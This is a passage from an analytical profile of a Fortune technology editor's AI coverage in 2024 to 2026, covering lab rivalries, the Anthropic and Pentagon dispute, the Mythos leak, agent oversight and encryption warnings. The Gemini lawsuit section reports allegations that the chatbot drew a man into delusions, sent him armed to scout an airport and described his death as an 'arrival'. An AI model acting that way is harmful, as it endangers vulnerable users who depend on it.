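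Meyer explained that developers had improved language models by training them on more data with more computing power. The Information and Reuters had now reported that OpenAI and other leading labs were seeing smaller improvements in their next models, possibly because they were running out of fresh data. The labs were responding with synthetic data, which is generated to resemble real data, and with techniques that improve a model's results during inference, when people are using it, rather than during training. Meyer added that critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the reports as vindication of their view that reliable AI would need other approaches.

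A week later, the Eye on AI newsletter discussed who might suffer if larger training runs stopped producing worthwhile gains. Fortune (2024) argued that a competitor with better inference chips could threaten Nvidia, which had optimised its most advanced chips for training. The newsletter also noted that since ChatGPT, OpenAI had not kept a lead of more than three months in most new capabilities.

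The headline was wrong as a forecast about AI in general. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

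Todd's review tests Meyer's item less directly. It covers predictions from about spring 2025 onwards, and a benchmark score measures the finished model, whether it improved through a larger training run or better use of computing power at inference. The returns from training alone could have diminished, as the labs reportedly saw in 2024, while the models kept improving quickly through the other methods Meyer listed.

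## Artificial intelligence as the main subject, 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, most of the headlines on Oreskovic's articles were about AI. Fortune lists his articles fifteen to a page, and the table below covers six of those pages. A headline counts as being about AI if it contains "AI" or "LLM", or names an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) or one of its models. Naming Google, Meta or Microsoft is not enough, although they also build models. The last column adds headlines that name a chip maker, such as Nvidia, or its chief executive.

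| Archive page | AI headlines out of 15 | With chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to June 2023 | 4 | 5 |
| July 2023 to January 2024 | 8 | 8 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 2 | 7 |
| May to September 2025 | 4 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 9 | 11 |
| October to December 2026 | 9 | 14 |

AI's share of his headlines rose unevenly. AI headlines were already a narrow majority in the second half of 2023, though three of those eight appeared on 14 and 15 December, around the Brainstorm AI conference. The figure for August 2024 to April 2025 is low partly because the counting rule excluded five headlines about Nvidia or Intel. The count also misses his AI columns from earlier in 2024, which fall between two of the pages.

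Two more lists from Fortune fill some of the gaps. With the autumn 2025 list included, artificial intelligence is the main subject of 9 of the 27 articles from May to October 2025. With the list up to 2 April 2026 included, it is the main subject of 12 of the 20 articles from that spring. Articles mainly about artificial intelligence therefore became the majority again at some point between November 2025 and early March 2026.

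Newsletters inflate the March figure. All fifteen headlines on that page come from Fortune Tech, which went out under Oreskovic's name on fifteen of the seventeen working days from 4 to 26 March. A newsletter's headline often comes from a colleague's item, as it did with David Meyer's piece on language models in 2024, so the number of headlines under Oreskovic's byline overstates how much he wrote.

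His editing leaves no byline. On 27 March he told readers he was "proud to report" that SABEW had honoured two Fortune features about technology, Jeff John Roberts's story on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and Jessica Mathews and Leo Schwartz's investigation of Elon Musk's tunnelling company. Neither was about AI, and he did not describe his own part in them. The count also excludes anything he says on air. His Fortune biography mentions frequent guest appearances on television and radio, including CNBC and BBC World News, but gives no dates or topics, so the evidence for his views on AI remains his writing.

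### From OpenAI's nonprofit to Anthropic's shares

In 2025 Oreskovic covered AI mostly as a competition between companies. In January he reported that Mark Zuckerberg saw no reason to rethink Meta's spending because of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model had unsettled investors.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in May 2025 it dropped a plan to end its nonprofit board's control of the business. Oreskovic's column of 6 May was headlined "OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions". "Retreat" presents the decision as a defeat for the company's management. The headline also led with the question of who governs an AI lab, which his 2014 report on DeepMind had not done.

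Two weeks later, he, Verne Kopytoff and Jeremy Kahn covered OpenAI's $6.5 billion deal to bring in Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Their headline described the deal as a bid to create "the next iPhone". In October he reported that OpenAI had launched a web browser, Atlas, to replace Google as the place where people start on the internet. At Reuters he had covered Google as the company that regulators and competitors worried about, but one of his headlines in October 2026 was "Google's journey back to the AI frontier".

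He was blunter about Apple, writing in a March 2026 news item that the company's trouble building its own AI had forced it to "swallow its pride". Bloomberg had reported that Apple would let people connect Siri, its voice assistant, to other companies' AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini. Oreskovic thought Apple might benefit by charging those companies for access. His business commentary typically starts with a technical failure and looks for a way to make money from it.

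On 5 November 2026 he reported the biggest fall in technology shares since the Covid pandemic. The headline attributed it to investors expecting the AI data centre boom to end early. Thirteen days later he reported that Anthropic had priced its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. When he covered Dario Amodei's warning in July 2023, the notable figure was the $450 million Anthropic had raised.

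The day before, Nvidia had raised its sales target for the next year by tens of billions of dollars, presumably the message to Wall Street that Oreskovic considered so well timed for Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that fill the data centres, so a higher target implied that its customers meant to keep building. But some of those customers can buy chips only while investors are willing to finance them. Nvidia's forecast and the market's enthusiasm for AI shares therefore depend partly on each other, so the forecast is less reassuring than it looks.

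### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

On three consecutive working days in March 2026, Fortune Tech led with a dispute between AI labs and the US military. Anthropic had pushed for strict limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Pentagon had collapsed. OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon. Some OpenAI employees objected, as did outside critics who thought the company had stepped in after Anthropic refused the terms.

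Oreskovic wrote little of this himself. *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026) opens with television comedies about the technology industry. Its headline closely matches a report from the previous evening, *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026), which also described investors with opposing views.

The next edition, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026), led with the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had run OpenAI's hardware and robotics teams since November 2024. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation than they got. Sharon Goldman wrote the item two days after covering the news in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about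 surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026). Oreskovic wrote the opening about Oracle, a business software company that he found in a surprising number of the week's big stories, from TikTok to OpenAI's data centres.

The following day, *Anthropic takes the fight to court* (Oreskovic, 2026) warned that President Trump might be planning a new order. Oreskovic gave his own opinion on 27 March, after a federal judge had temporarily blocked the administration's ban on Anthropic. The judge found that the Pentagon's designation of the company's technology as a supply chain risk seemed "Orwellian" and punitive. Oreskovic thought the judge's wording did not "bode well for the government's case", but noted that the main legal battle was still to come.

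That is a reasonable prediction about a lawsuit, though a higher court might disagree with the first judge. It does not show whether Oreskovic thinks a lab should be able to refuse military uses of its models.

### The Gemini lawsuit and the Mythos leak

Two of the most serious AI stories published under his name that month were also by a colleague, the technology reporter Beatrice Nolan. The 5 March edition, *Like OpenAI, Google's AI chatbot is being accused of wrongful death* (Oreskovic, 2026), led with a lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide in October 2025 at age 36. His father, Joel, had sued Google the day before in a federal court in San Jose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

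Gavalas had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, for shopping and travel plans during a difficult divorce. His father alleges that over several weeks it drew him into a fantasy of federal surveillance and espionage, in which Gemini was his sentient wife. He also alleges that Gemini sent his son, armed with knives, to scout a cargo hub at Miami airport, and later told him his death would be a spiritual "arrival". His legal argument is that Google designed the product to hold people's attention at the expense of their safety. Google replied that Gemini had repeatedly identified itself as an AI and referred Gavalas to crisis services.

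Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot could give the correct warnings and still reinforce the delusion between warnings. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give the warnings. Nolan attributed the allegations to the suit and included Google's defence.

Oreskovic wrote his own section of the newsletter that day about Apple's new $599 laptop, which has a smartphone chip. He compared Apple's choice of chip with Porsche's decision in the 1970s to sell a cheaper car with a Volkswagen van engine. The contrast between the laptop and the Gavalas case is jarring, but it follows from the newsletter's format. Neither the headline, which calls the case a "tragic story", nor Oreskovic's section includes an opinion on Google's liability.

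The second of Nolan's stories, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), was an exclusive published late on 26 March. It revealed a model that Anthropic had not announced. The company had left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The same store held details of an invitation-only summit in Europe for chief executives, part of Anthropic's effort to sell its models to large companies.

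Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with a small group of customers, called it the most capable it had built, and said it was being "deliberate" about the release. The next morning's newsletter was *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company's statement is both a safety warning and an advertisement, since customers will want a model that is too powerful to release freely. The leak showed more clearly that Anthropic had failed to secure its own files, even as it feared what its model could do to other people's computer security.

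Oreskovic commented on neither point, although the story came from his own newsroom. His contribution was probably to help decide how prominently to run it, but the newsletter does not show how much of that decision was his.

### Checking the work of AI agents

His own reporting on accountability came from Brainstorm Tech, held in Aspen, Colorado, in June 2026. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a problem for companies that give tasks to AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents make mistakes, and they work faster than people can check them. Oreskovic assumed that most businesses "cannot afford to sit out the AI revolution", so he asked how to manage the risk rather than whether to accept it.

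He defined accountability as being able to retrace every step an AI system took in performing a task. Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving car company May Mobility, said this matters because his cars will eventually make mistakes, and he has to be able to find the cause and show regulators that he has fixed it. Caitlin Halferty of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and tax specialists, also wanted users to be able to validate whatever a model produces.

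Several speakers proposed using AI systems to check each other. Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, compared this to a newsroom, where one agent writes and another edits, solely to find the writer's errors. She insisted that the two be separate systems: "You don't want AI to grade its own work." The comparison suits a report by an editor, but it makes the method sound more reliable than it is. An editor brings different knowledge to a story and can ask the reporter for proof. Two agents built on the same or similar models may share blind spots, in which case the second check would increase confidence in the work without making it more accurate.

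Gregor Stewart, the chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, said that with enough work to audit, "you can't truly be accountable". He thought programming was about a year ahead of other fields in facing this problem, because nobody wants to read ten thousand lines of machine-written code. He expected companies to borrow procedures that safety-critical industries developed decades ago for human workers. Oreskovic agreed that a "smart structure" for verification would become increasingly critical.

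Three days later he returned to the subject in *How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans* (Oreskovic, 2026). The usual advice for high-stakes work is to keep a "human in the loop" who approves the system's decisions, and he asked what companies should do when that isn't possible. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, said his firm already handled trillions of transactions and would "never have enough humans" once agents began dealing with other agents. Anthony Moisant of Indeed, a jobs site with 645 million job seekers, recommended constantly testing whether results match the outcome the company wants.

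Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero offered the clearest rule. She said a company can let an agent work largely alone on a task with a definite right answer, because it can test the results, but that removing the person is much harder when the task requires judgement. Her rule works well for bookkeeping but is less helpful in health care, which LaShonda Anderson-Williams of Salesforce had raised as a case where an error can be fatal. Many medical decisions need judgement, and a large hospital system makes a great many of them. The rule implies, though nobody in the article said so, that agents should make fewer of those decisions if there are too few people to review them.

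All the speakers worked for companies that sell or use AI, so they were well placed to describe the problem. But Oreskovic gave no error rates for their methods and quoted no one who thought a company should slow down. His two articles raise useful questions, but they are much less useful as evidence that the proposed checks work.

### The joint call for stronger encryption

On 2 December 2026, eight technology companies urged organisations to move faster in replacing their existing encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Oreskovic reported the statement the same day in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* (Oreskovic, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also signed it. Governments and businesses had been working on the change for years. The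 new worry was that AI, which was getting better at difficult mathematics, might break existing systems sooner.

The signatories cited an advisory that US security agencies had issued earlier the same day. Oreskovic then turned to Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was willing to say more. Prince wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." When asked which systems were at risk, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most widely used kinds, was at risk.

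Other users of X objected that the agencies had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Oreskovic pointed out that the same advisory mentioned discoveries by AI companies affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and called this confusing. The two statements are compatible, since a discovery can weaken some systems without exposing most of them at once. But the agencies had not named the systems or explained the discoveries, so readers could not tell how far Prince's alarm differed from the agencies' calmer assessment.

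A few days earlier, Anthropic had also published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many post-quantum systems. Britain's cybersecurity agency described that work as separate from the unpublished discoveries, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The distinction is important because the lattice results concern the newer encryption that companies were telling everyone to move to.

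The headline of the wire story ABC News ran, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), presented the companies as supporting the government. Oreskovic's headline emphasised the urgency and the rarity of a joint statement, and his first sentence mentioned "alarm bells". He still kept close to his Reuters habits, attributing the fear to observers and the warning to Prince, and printing the evidence against both without taking a side.

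### The "reality distortion field"

Two weeks before the encryption story, Fortune published *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026), a magazine essay that Oreskovic wrote as a resident of San Francisco. It opens in a former mattress showroom where six-foot humanoid robots, some with steel claws, fight in front of devoted fans. Oreskovic had presented robots as a danger in his 2022 column on armed robots, but here he presents them as entertainment. He jokes that after the mattresses, sleep itself may be the next thing to go.

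He had also visited Subsense, a Palo Alto start-up developing a way to connect brains to computers without surgery. Users would snort nanoparticles controlled by a cap somewhere between a baseball cap and a bicycle helmet. One of Subsense's advisers is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, now 78, who had appeared in Oreskovic's 2014 DeepMind story. Kurzweil said he wanted his smartphone inside his head because he was tired of losing it. He also predicted that by 2032 people would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends lives faster than people age.

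Oreskovic does not try to refute any of this, asking "who's to say" that people won't have nanoparticles in their brains in a couple of years. He also describes smaller oddities, such as billboards telling employers to stop hiring humans, a reported $20 an hour for walking robot dogs, and a café selling a "Coretado" named after CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. Living among such things makes it hard for him to tell Silicon Valley from a satire of it.

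Beneath the jokes, Oreskovic argues that this boom differs from the internet boom of the 1990s. The internet was new, he writes, but it "didn't defy our understanding of nature or consciousness". Investors then were betting on whether businesses would work, and when the bubble burst, the businesses failed. With AI, he thinks people have lost some of their shared sense of reality, because even the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic admit they don't really know how their models work, a fact he calls "disconcerting".

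Oreskovic is right that the models are poorly understood, and this is a more serious point than anything in his account of the robot fights. But it doesn't fully support his contrast with the dotcom years. Engineers may be unable to explain a model's behaviour even if nothing about it contradicts what we know of nature, just as doctors used anaesthetics long before they could explain them. The gaps in understanding also don't explain the nanoparticles or the coffee, which look like ordinary boom-time excess. The older kind of risk also remained. Less than two weeks earlier, Oreskovic had reported that investors were selling technology shares because they doubted the data-centre boom would last. That boom is a bet on business models, much like the one he remembers from the dotcom years.

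The essay is also the clearest example from 2026 of Oreskovic using the freedom of a signed piece. He writes "we", makes fun of his city and admits to feeling disoriented, especially as someone who covers technology for a living. The encryption report dealt with more immediate stakes, and the closest he came to a personal reaction in it was the word "confusingly".
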